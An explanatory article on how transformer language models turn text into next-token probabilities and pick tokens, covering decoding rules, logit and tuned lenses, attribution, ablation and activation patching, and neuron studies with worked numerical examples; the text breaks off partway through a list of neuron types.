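# How large language models choose their outputs: evidence from neurons, attention heads and theory

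## What happens when a language model chooses its next token?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how a text is likely to continue. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network then uses the tokens so far to compute the next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A short separate procedure, the decoding rule, picks one token from that distribution and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Chatbots and coding assistants produce nearly everything they write this way.

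The network is almost always a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Engineers specify its arithmetic before training, but the billions of numbers set during training are hard to interpret. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what those numbers do. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

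### From a token to a score for every candidate

Take the text "She poured the tea into the" and suppose that each word is one token. The prediction comes out at the last position, so follow the final "the". Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of learned numbers, the embedding matrix $W_E$. The row for "the" becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position, written $x^0$. It is a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. (A transformer also needs a signal for word order, which the formulas here leave out.)

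From then on every layer adds something to the list:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and $f_i^l$ is the output of its feed-forward neurons. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds the negative of it, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads remove information this way. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have already written to the stream for every dimension in it. With so many neurons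 per dimension, there is little reason to expect a single dimension to have a single meaning.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head gives each position $j$, up to and including the current one, a weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The weights add up to 1. It then adds a weighted sum of transformed copies to the current residual stream:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

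The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head gets its information, and $d_k$ is the length of the vectors they produce. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and how that affects the position receiving it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable, so researchers can study them one at a time. For example, at the final "the", a head might put most of its weight on "tea" and copy information that later raises the score of "cup". The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

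The feed-forward block then works on each position by itself. In the formulation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, its output is a sum over neurons:

$$f_i = \sum_u n_u\, w_u^{\text{out}}, \qquad n_u = g\!\left(x_i \cdot w_u^{\text{in}}\right)$$

Neuron $u$ has an input vector, which acts as a pattern detector, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation $n_u$. Training fixes both vectors, so only the activation changes from text to text. One could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the matrices around it to match without changing the model's behaviour, so the stream's individual dimensions need not mean anything. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because the non-linear function $g$ applies to each one separately. A single neuron is therefore more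 sensible to study than a single dimension of the residual stream, though it need not have a single clear function.

After the last layer comes the final LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the list, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry:

$$\operatorname{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Modern transformers also apply this operation in front of every attention and feed-forward block. Some, such as Meta's Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then supplies one column $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the logit of that token is a dot product:

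$$z_v = \operatorname{LN}(x^L)\cdot u_v$$

A token scores highly when the final residual stream points in the direction of its column. Since the residual stream is itself a sum, the logit splits into a sum as well. With LayerNorm left out,

$$z_v = \Big(x^0 + \sum_{l,h}\text{head}^{l,h} + \sum_{l} f^{l}\Big)\cdot u_v$$

so every head and every neuron makes a direct contribution to the score of every token. Much of interpretability rests on this line. The starting term $x^0 \cdot u_v$ involves no layers at all and can carry only facts about which token tends to follow which, and Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack". The catch is LayerNorm. The split is exact only for someone who treats $\sigma$ as a fixed number, while in the running model $\sigma$ depends on everything that the components have written.

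### From scores to a pick

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "cup", "mug" and "hat", with logits 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to about 28.47. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the gaps between logits matter. A gap of 1 always makes the token with the higher logit about 2.72 times as probable as the other, which is why researchers often measure a component's effect on the difference between two logits.

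At this point the network has finished its computation, but no token has been picked. The word "choose" can refer to either of two steps. The network chooses "cup" in the sense that it gives "cup" the highest probability. The decoding rule then picks the token that is actually output, which may well be "mug". *Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), defines decoding as the procedures that turn a model's output distributions into output sequences, and distinguishes it from training and prompting. The common decoding rules are a few lines of code and contain nothing learned.

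Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, here "cup". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In effect, the computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and returns "cup" if it falls below 0.705, "mug" if it falls between 0.705 and 0.965, and "hat" otherwise.

Most other rules change the distribution before the draw. Temperature divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

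$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$ the logits become 6, 4 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Changing the temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability, and as $T$ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy choice.

Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, "cup" is not enough by itself because its probability is 0.705. Adding "mug" brings the total to 0.965, so top-p sampling drops "hat" and rescales the other two probabilities to about 0.731 and 0.269.

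Top-k with $k = 2$ would give the same answer here, but it always keeps two tokens, whereas the number top-p keeps depends on the shape of the distribution. With a threshold of 0.9, top-p would keep only one token if that token held 0.95 of the probability, and ninety if a hundred tokens were equally likely. Holtzman and colleagues found that the set holding most of the probability tends to range from one token to about a thousand.

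Providers have long let users choose these settings. *The Temperature Parameter*, a help page from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, recommends a temperature of 0.0 for coding and mathematics, 1.3 for conversation and 1.5 for poetry. In the example, a temperature of 1.5 would raise the probability of "hat" from 0.035 to 0.082. Google Cloud warns that a small amount of variation is still possible at a temperature of 0, which ought to produce the same text on every run. Even with a fixed random seed, Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response, according to its *Content generation parameters* page.

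The makers of the leading models have recently been removing sampling settings. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in its Gemini interface in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove temperature, top-p and the options that return token probabilities whenever reasoning is switched on, and developers cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. These models still use some decoding rule, but outsiders cannot tune it, and with OpenAI's reasoning models they cannot see the probabilities it acts on. Outsiders who want to study the full distribution have to use models with downloadable weights.

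### Measuring confidence and change

Two quantities summarise what a distribution looks like and how far something has moved it. Entropy measures spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

The entropy of the original three probabilities is about 0.714 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if one token were certain and about 1.099 if all three were equally likely. High entropy means low confidence about the next token, but the model's distribution over meanings can still be narrow. For example, "cup" and "mug" would do almost equally well in the tea sentence, and Ferrando and colleagues point out that tokens with equivalent meanings often compete for the same probability.

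KL divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q_v \ln \frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

It is 0 when the two are identical. The table applies both measures to the example, with the unchanged distribution as $p$.

| Setting | cup | mug | hat | Entropy | KL divergence from unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.714 | 0 |
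| Temperature 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.380 | 0.094 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.607 | 0.311 | 0.082 | 0.872 | 0.035 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.582 | 0.036 |
| Greedy choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.349 |

Reversing the direction changes the KL divergence. For temperature 0.5 it becomes 0.145 instead of 0.094, and for top-p it becomes infinite, because "hat" has a positive probability in the original distribution and zero probability after the cut. KL divergence is also useful for experiments on the network itself. If a researcher ablates a neuron, the divergence measures any change in the probabilities, even if "cup" is still the most likely token.

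### From one token to a long answer

Suppose the draw returns "mug". The program appends it to the text, looks up its row in the embedding matrix, and runs the layers again at the new position. The embedding of "mug" is the same whether the token's probability was 0.26 or 0.99, so the new input doesn't show how likely the token was. Attention heads at the new position can still get some trace of this from the intermediate residual streams at earlier positions.

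The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each computed from everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can be low even when each token is likely. If the top token has a probability of 0.705 at each of ten steps, the resulting text has a probability of only about 3%. Greedy choice also does not reliably find the most probable text. Suppose that the best continuation after "cup" has a probability of 0.3 and the best one after "mug" has 0.9. The path through "cup" then has a probability of about 0.21 and the path through "mug" about 0.23, but greedy choice has already selected "cup". Searching every path is impractical for all but very short texts. Beam search is a compromise that keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial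 texts at each step.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is one whose developers have trained it to write a long one. The model generates these tokens in the same loop as any others. One visible effect, according to Anthropic's guide, is that thinking tokens count towards the limit on a response's length, so a model given a low limit can reach it before writing any of its answer. Claude Fable 5.2 can produce up to 128,000 tokens for one request, which could mean computing 128,000 next-token distributions and picking a token from each, with every pick becoming part of the input for all the later ones.

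### What an explanation has to explain

Someone who asks why a model wrote a certain word may be asking why that token ranked above another. Ferrando and colleagues give the example "A report about the Impressionists has", where the question is why "has" got a higher logit than "have". A good answer would identify the heads and neurons that widened the gap between the two logits, and the earlier words they responded to.

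Halving every logit makes the probability distribution much flatter but leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. A component can therefore change how confident the model is without favouring any token, and some neurons appear to do roughly that.

If a model samples "mug" at a probability of 0.260, the network's internals explain that probability but not why "mug" was picked this time, which also depended on the decoding rule and a random number. Greedy choice always picks the most probable token, so the pick is trivial to explain, which is one reason to use greedy choice in experiments.

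As the output gets longer, so does the path of earlier choices that leads to each new token. Suppose a reasoning model makes an arithmetic slip at token 40 of its chain of thought and states a wrong answer at token 9,000. By then the wrong answer may have a probability close to 1, and the ranking of candidate tokens, the model's confidence and the final pick may all look normal. Even a complete account of the final step would only trace the answer back to the earlier text, without explaining the slip.

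## How can a chosen token be traced to layers, heads and neurons?

Researchers can trace the final step in much more detail than the path that leads to it. They use two kinds of tools, readouts and causal tests. Readouts translate an internal vector into scores for tokens without changing anything in the model. Causal tests overwrite part of the computation and compare the output before and after. Readouts take little enough compute to run at every layer for every token, but only a causal test can show that the output depends on the information a readout detects.

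### Reading tokens from the middle layers

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes the residual stream after some middle layer and applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, as if that layer had been the last:

$$q^l = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{LN}(x^l)\, W_U\big)$$

This is the same as setting every later layer's output to zero. It gives a full distribution over the vocabulary at each layer, which one can compare with the model's real next-token distribution.

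The first test was on the largest version of GPT-2, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The earliest layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and the candidates improved through the later layers. For example, one prompt was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, where the correct word after "model with 175" is "billion". The lens gave "million" in the middle layers, and the model's final prediction was a comma. Another prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked first in the readout only in the very last layers.

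The transformer's design doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. A model can work just as well with a rotated residual stream, so a network could use a different rotation at every layer, and the lens would then give gibberish until the end. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate the stream this way: each layer only adds to the stream, and a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one.

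The logit lens works less well on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, two openly available models, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. On a third model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. They averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's own averages. The KL divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers (a bit is about 0.69 nats). On the same measure, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters differs from one with 12 billion by only 0.0068 bits.

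Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned translation in front of the unembedding:

$$q^l = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{LN}(x^l M_l + b_l)\, W_U\big)$$

The tuned lens has a separate matrix $M_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer. Training adjusts them to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, while the model stays frozen. The tuned lens was far less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions were better at every layer.

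The lens is trained to match the model's output, not the word that actually came next in the text. This doesn't reward the lens for adding information the model lacks, but it does reward it for anticipating the model's output. Suppose the residual stream at layer 5 holds little more than "poured" and "tea", and the model usually goes on from there to output "cup". A well-trained lens will then give "cup" at layer 5, whether or not any layer has computed it yet. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the learned translation may hide intermediate steps in this way.

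A more recent lens replaces the trained matrix with an average of derivatives. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts and then apply the unembedding. The top tokens of this "Jacobian lens" are therefore words that the current state tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens gave "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token. The Jacobian lens is better suited to finding intermediate concepts than to following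 one next-token prediction through the whole network.

### Splitting a logit among components

A lens describes the whole residual stream after a layer. Direct logit attribution goes down to single heads and neurons, using the fact that every logit is a sum of their contributions. To explain why token $w$ beat token $o$, take the vector $c$ that a component added at the last position and compute

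$$\text{contribution of } c = c \cdot (u_w - u_o)$$

where $u_w$ and $u_o$ are the two tokens' columns in the unembedding. A positive number means that the component favoured $w$. For a neuron, $c$ is its activation times its output vector. An attention head's output is itself a sum over earlier positions, so Ferrando and colleagues note that one can split its contribution again and see how much came from each earlier word. The calculation treats the LayerNorm scale as a constant, which gives the wrong picture for some neurons.

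In the earlier tea sentence, "cup" had a logit of 3 and "mug" a logit of 2. The figures below are invented, but a real attribution has the same form.

| Component | Adds to "cup" | Adds to "mug" | Adds to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting embedding | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head A, attending to "tea" | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Head B, attending to "poured" | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Neuron C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
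| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Head B raises the logit of "cup" but raises that of "mug" by more, so its net effect favors "mug". Neuron C's contribution of 0.5 could be an activation of 2.5 multiplied by 0.2, the dot product of its output vector with $u_{\text{cup}} - u_{\text{mug}}$.

The attribution covers only what a component writes directly towards the two tokens. Suppose a head D, in layer 2, copies "tea" to the last position in a form that points towards no particular token, and neuron C becomes active only because of it. D then scores zero, and the effect is attributed entirely to C.

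Later components can also delete what earlier ones wrote. If an early head adds 2 to the gap and a later block removes that 2, the attribution scores them 2 and −2. Someone who looked only at the largest positive scores would pick out the head, even though its contribution was gone before the unembedding. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows such erasure making the attribution misleading in a four-layer transformer.

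### Removing and replacing components

The obvious way to find out whether head D matters is to take it away. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the general form of such a test as

$$\Delta F(c) = F\big(\operatorname{do}(c \leftarrow \tilde c)\big) - F(c)$$

$F$ is a number computed from the output, such as the difference between two logits. The "do" means the researcher replaces the component's output $c$ with a substitute $\tilde c$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Later components recompute their outputs, so the result includes D's effect through neuron C.

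Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many texts. The two can give quite different results. Suppose neuron C, which is active on almost all text, adds 0.5 to the cup–mug gap on this text and 0.4 on average. If nothing downstream reacts, zero ablation shrinks the gap by 0.5 and mean ablation shrinks it by 0.1. Mean ablation removes only what differs from the average on this text. Zero ablation also removes the average output, which later layers may depend on, and can push those layers into states that never occur in normal use.

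Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model reads "Rome is in" and predicts "Italy". When the researcher replaces the output of one feed-forward block with its output from a run on "Paris is in", the prediction changes to "France". This is good evidence that the block carries information about which country to name. But patching can only detect effects of the differences between the two prompts. Both prompts here call for a country, so the experiment doesn't show which components make the model output a country at all.

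Path patching is a finer variant that replaces a component's output only along chosen connections. For example, changing only what neuron C receives from head D, while leaving D's other connections unchanged, could separate D's effect through C from its direct effect on the logits.

Patching can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, depending on the direction of the patch. A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. To test this, a researcher starts from the normal run and either ablates the component or patches in its activity from a prompt that calls for a different answer. A component is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network lacks the relevant information. To test this, the researcher starts from the run on the other prompt and patches in only that component's activity from the normal run.

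A component can be sufficient for an output without being necessary, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose heads E and F both copy "tea" and either one is enough to put "cup" on top. Each head is then sufficient, but neither is necessary, because ablating just one leaves "cup" on top. If the model needs both copies, each head is necessary and neither is sufficient. In real networks, later components can also partly make up for an ablated one, which is called self-repair. Finding no effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component was idle. The components of a circuit are supposed to be sufficient as a group, and several different circuits can pass that test for the same behaviour.

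Patching every component separately takes at least one run of the model for each, and large models have thousands of heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gradient attribution is a cheap approximation. It assumes that the output responds to a component in a straight line:

$$\log p_v(\tilde c) - \log p_v(c) \approx (\tilde c - c) \cdot \nabla_c \log p_v$$

If a component's activation $c$ is replaced with zeros, the estimated drop in log probability is $c \cdot \nabla_c \log p_v$, the activation times the gradient of the log probability. One forward pass and one backward pass give this estimate for every component.

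We can check the approximation on neuron C. The gradient of $\log p_{\text{cup}}$ is $1 - 0.705 = 0.295$ with respect to the logit of "cup" and $-0.260$ with respect to the logit of "mug". Neuron C adds 0.6 to "cup" and 0.1 to "mug", and we assume it adds nothing to "hat". Its score is then $0.6 \times 0.295 - 0.1 \times 0.260 \approx 0.15$. Removing those contributions lowers the probability of "cup" from 0.705 to 0.589, a fall of 0.18 in the log probability, so the estimate is about a sixth too low.

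Gradient scores become much less reliable when the model is nearly certain. If "cup" already had a probability of 0.999, the gradient at the logits would be close to zero, and so would the score of every component, including any that the prediction depended on. Using the gap between two logits instead of the log probability avoids this failure. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers usually rank components by gradient, then test the top candidates by patching or ablation.

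*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) starts from one prediction and works back down through the layers, keeping only the connections that made up a large share of each sum. It does this about 100 times faster than typical patching methods. In OPT-125M, for a text about a war that began in 1732, it picked out a feed-forward block in layer 10 that raised the scores of numbers above 32, which would make the war end after it started. The tool never intervenes on the model, so its output is a short list of components worth testing.

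### How a prediction forms with depth

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports that a model's final top-ranked token can often be read right after layer 1. The paper covers eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 families. In the two largest, the paper's "representation lens" ranked the final token first about 20% of the time at layer 1, out of a vocabulary of around 100,000, though the detailed results give 28% to 33% for that layer. The logit lens ranked it first about 1% of the time in the early layers.

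Both lenses take the same residual stream and use the same unembedding. The representation lens is a tuned lens, which Lombardo and colleagues trained with the original tuned-lens code. Its matrix is $M_l = I + A_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A_l$ is a learned correction. Setting $A_l$ and the bias $b_l$ to zero gives the logit lens, so the whole difference between 20% and 1% comes from these two learned terms. The researchers interpret this to mean that the information is present from the start, but in directions that the unembedding does not pick up.

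They use the correction in a new way. For each layer, they find the directions in the residual stream along which $A_l$ acts most strongly, then measure how much these directions overlap with those of the next layer. The overlap rises through the early layers, stays roughly level for a long stretch and falls towards the end. They divide the layers into three phases, with a boundary at each point where this trend changes.

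| Phase | Average share of layers | Final token ranked first, representation lens | Final token ranked first, logit lens | What the layers add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding multiplexing | 20% | 20% rising to 35% | about 1% | New directions, until the stream stops spreading out |
| Hoisting overriding | 59% | rising to about 56% | 3–10% | Changes that favour one candidate without using more directions |
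| Focal convergence | 21% | still rising | 30–50% | Much larger changes, in few directions |

In their interpretation, the early layers add several candidate tokens to the residual stream at once, the middle layers strengthen one relative to the others, and the last layers write that token in a form the unembedding can use. The middle phase accounts for nearly all the extra layers in bigger models. In the Qwen models, it grew by about 0.89 layers for each layer added.

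The measurements are consistent across the two families, but their interpretation is less certain. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they did not intervene on any model. They also derive the phase boundaries from the lens's correction matrix rather than directly from the network's computation. The lens has less to correct near the output, so some of the late fall in overlap could reflect the lens as much as the model.

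Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) based an earlier account of stages partly on interventions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. After most of these changes, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. The main exception was deleting the first layer, which made the next-token distribution very spread out. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers did similar damage.

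They proposed four stages based on this and other measurements. In "detokenization", early attention heads combine nearby tokens into words and names. In "feature engineering", the model builds up information about the context, while the logit lens shows almost no progress towards an answer. In "prediction ensembling", which starts about halfway through, many components raise the probability of plausible next tokens. In "residual sharpening", the model removes leftover information that would make the output distribution less sharp. They stress that the boundaries are fuzzy and several stages can overlap.

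The first stage now has direct causal support in at least one model. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching on carefully matched pairs of inputs to find where Llama2-7B assembles English words from their pieces. They traced this to layer 1, where attention heads pass a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward block combines that signal with the last piece's own embedding. The later stages don't have this kind of evidence, and the two accounts place them differently. Lad and colleagues put the start of the shift to concrete predictions at about the middle of the model, while Lombardo and colleagues put the start of their final phase about four fifths of the way up. The two groups studied different models and used different measurements to mark the boundaries.

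*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used tuned lenses to read out early predictions from four models as they continued Wikipedia passages. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at layer 1 were among the ten most common tokens in the language, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early common tokens were no longer the top prediction by the last layer.

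That makes the figure of 20% at layer 1 much less surprising. In some of the matches, the lens will have given a very common token that also happened to be the model's final choice. Others can be predicted from the current token alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Comparing the lens with a table that lists the most frequent next token for each token would show how many of the matches depend on more than the current token.

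The two lenses also give different results for the same states. Gupta and colleagues found that in the early layers the logit lens mostly gives rare tokens, while the tuned lens gives common ones. To check whether the tuned lens had simply learned to favour common tokens in training, they trained a new one, giving "the" a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, so the training loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show that any later layer uses an early "the".

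Some words become readable at earlier layers than others. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, words like "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. This is partly because a readout that nearly always gives common tokens will be right early whenever the answer is a common token. The results on factual answers are harder to explain this way. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Later tokens are much easier to predict once the earlier ones are given, as "York" is after "New".

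### When is a token decided?

Barez and colleagues argue that a lens only shows what information someone can recover from a state, and the model may never use that information. So if the lens gives "cup" at layer 5, the model may not have chosen "cup" by then. A network could also compute "cup" early but store it in directions that the logit lens cannot translate until the last layer.

We can call a token decided by layer $l$ if the residual stream at the last position after that layer is enough to produce it, even in a different context. Until then, attention heads in later layers can bring in information from earlier words that changes the result. This definition is more useful than saying that the prompt decides the token, though in one sense it does, because a transformer's arithmetic involves no chance and the prompt therefore fixes the whole next-token distribution before layer 1 has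 run.

Gupta and colleagues tested this directly with activation patching. They had models answer multiple-choice exam questions with A, B, C or D and classify the sentiment of sentences as "positive" or "negative". They then copied the residual stream at the last position from a sentiment run into the same layer of an exam run. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative" when they patched later layers.

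So around the middle of the network, the state at the last position starts to determine which kind of answer the model gives. The tuned lens had placed this change at about the same depth, at the layer where the valid options first filled the top ranks. This agreement supports the lens, because the patching experiment did not use it. The two methods also agreed for GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, but not for Llama3-8B. There the lens placed the change too late, partly because it ranked "neutral" highly, which was not an option.

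However, the experiment locates only the choice between letters and sentiment words. Patching between two exam questions with different correct letters would locate the choice of B over C. If the answer switched to the donor question's letter only from layer 25 on, a lens that gave the right letter at layer 15 would have detected a tendency toward that letter rather than a decision.

Other interventions would separate the two further:

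- Remove only the direction that the lens relies on for "cup" and leave the rest of the state alone. If the probability of "cup" barely moves, the information was readable but the output did not depend on it, unless later components repaired the loss. Belrose and colleagues did something close to this when they ablated the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens, and found that these also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. That shows that the lens and the model rely on similar features overall, but not that any particular early reading was used.
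- Exchange two tokens' directions. Gurnee and colleagues describe a patch that measures how far a state points along the Jacobian lens's directions for two tokens and swaps the two amounts. If "cup" and "mug" then trade places in the output, those directions control the choice.
- Stop the last position from attending to earlier words after layer $l$. If "cup" still comes out on top, all the information it needed had already arrived. The later layers might still have had to work on it, though.

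These tests can show by which layer a token is settled, but they may not find one layer that settles it. When Lad and colleagues deleted a single layer from the middle of the network, the top prediction usually stayed the same. Each of those layers may contribute a little to many predictions without being necessary for most of them.

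## What do neurons contribute to the choice of a token?

Feed-forward neurons hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading a feed-forward layer as a memory, with each neuron's input vector $w_u^{\text{in}}$ as a key and its output vector $w_u^{\text{out}}$ as the corresponding value. On this view, a key matches some pattern in the text so far, and its value raises the scores of tokens that tend to follow that pattern. The layer returns a weighted sum of all the values whose keys match.

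### From patterns to tokens

To test the keys, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly about wording, such as a neuron in layer 1 that responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common in the upper layers, where one neuron responded to passages about television shows. The test covers only each neuron's strongest activations, so a neuron could also respond more weakly to quite different text.

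The evidence on values, the neurons' output vectors, is more mixed. For each neuron, the researchers compared the token its output vector scored highest with the token that came next in the neuron's top passage. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the layers above, the match rate rose to 3.5%, thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, but the great majority of neurons still showed no match.

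A single neuron also rarely determines its layer's output. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any neuron in it.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at the whole list of tokens that a neuron favours. With LayerNorm left out, neuron $u$ changes the logit of token $v$ by

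$$\Delta z_v = \underbrace{n_u}_{\text{depends on the text}} \times \underbrace{\big(w_u^{\text{out}} \cdot u_v\big)}_{\text{fixed by training}}$$

Adding $\Delta z_v$ to a token's score multiplies its weight by $e^{\Delta z_v}$ before the softmax divides by the total. In the tea example, neuron C has fixed scores of 0.24 for "cup" and 0.04 for "mug". With an activation of 2.5, it adds 0.6 to "cup" and 0.1 to "mug", which multiplies their weights by about 1.82 and 1.11. Doubling the activation would raise these factors to about 3.32 and 1.22. The text affects the activation but not the fixed scores, so it can change the size of a neuron's effect but not which tokens the neuron favours relative to others.

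Annotators then looked for themes among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of sampled neurons. One neuron in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fitted a theme. So did 16% of those for random vectors, which shows that people find a fair number of patterns in noise. The contrast was clearer for themes based on meaning, at 24.9% against 4%.

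### Promoting and suppressing

A neuron can make the model more likely to choose "cup" by raising that token's logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers mostly work by raising logits. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they examined the layer at which the token finally chosen became the top candidate and stayed there. The ten largest neuron contributions in that layer added 1.3 to the token's score on average, though individual contributions ranged from −4.9 to 8.5. When a layer displaced the top candidate, the average for that candidate was 0.1, so it lost first place because the scores of other tokens rose. Both averages were close to zero in the second model they studied, which makes the general claim less secure.

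Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that the answer depends on the layer. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding and sorted neurons by the shape of the resulting list of scores:

- Prediction neurons raise a small, related set of tokens and leave the rest roughly alone. One raised the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
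- Suppression neurons lower such a set. One lowered tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two, for example raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't.

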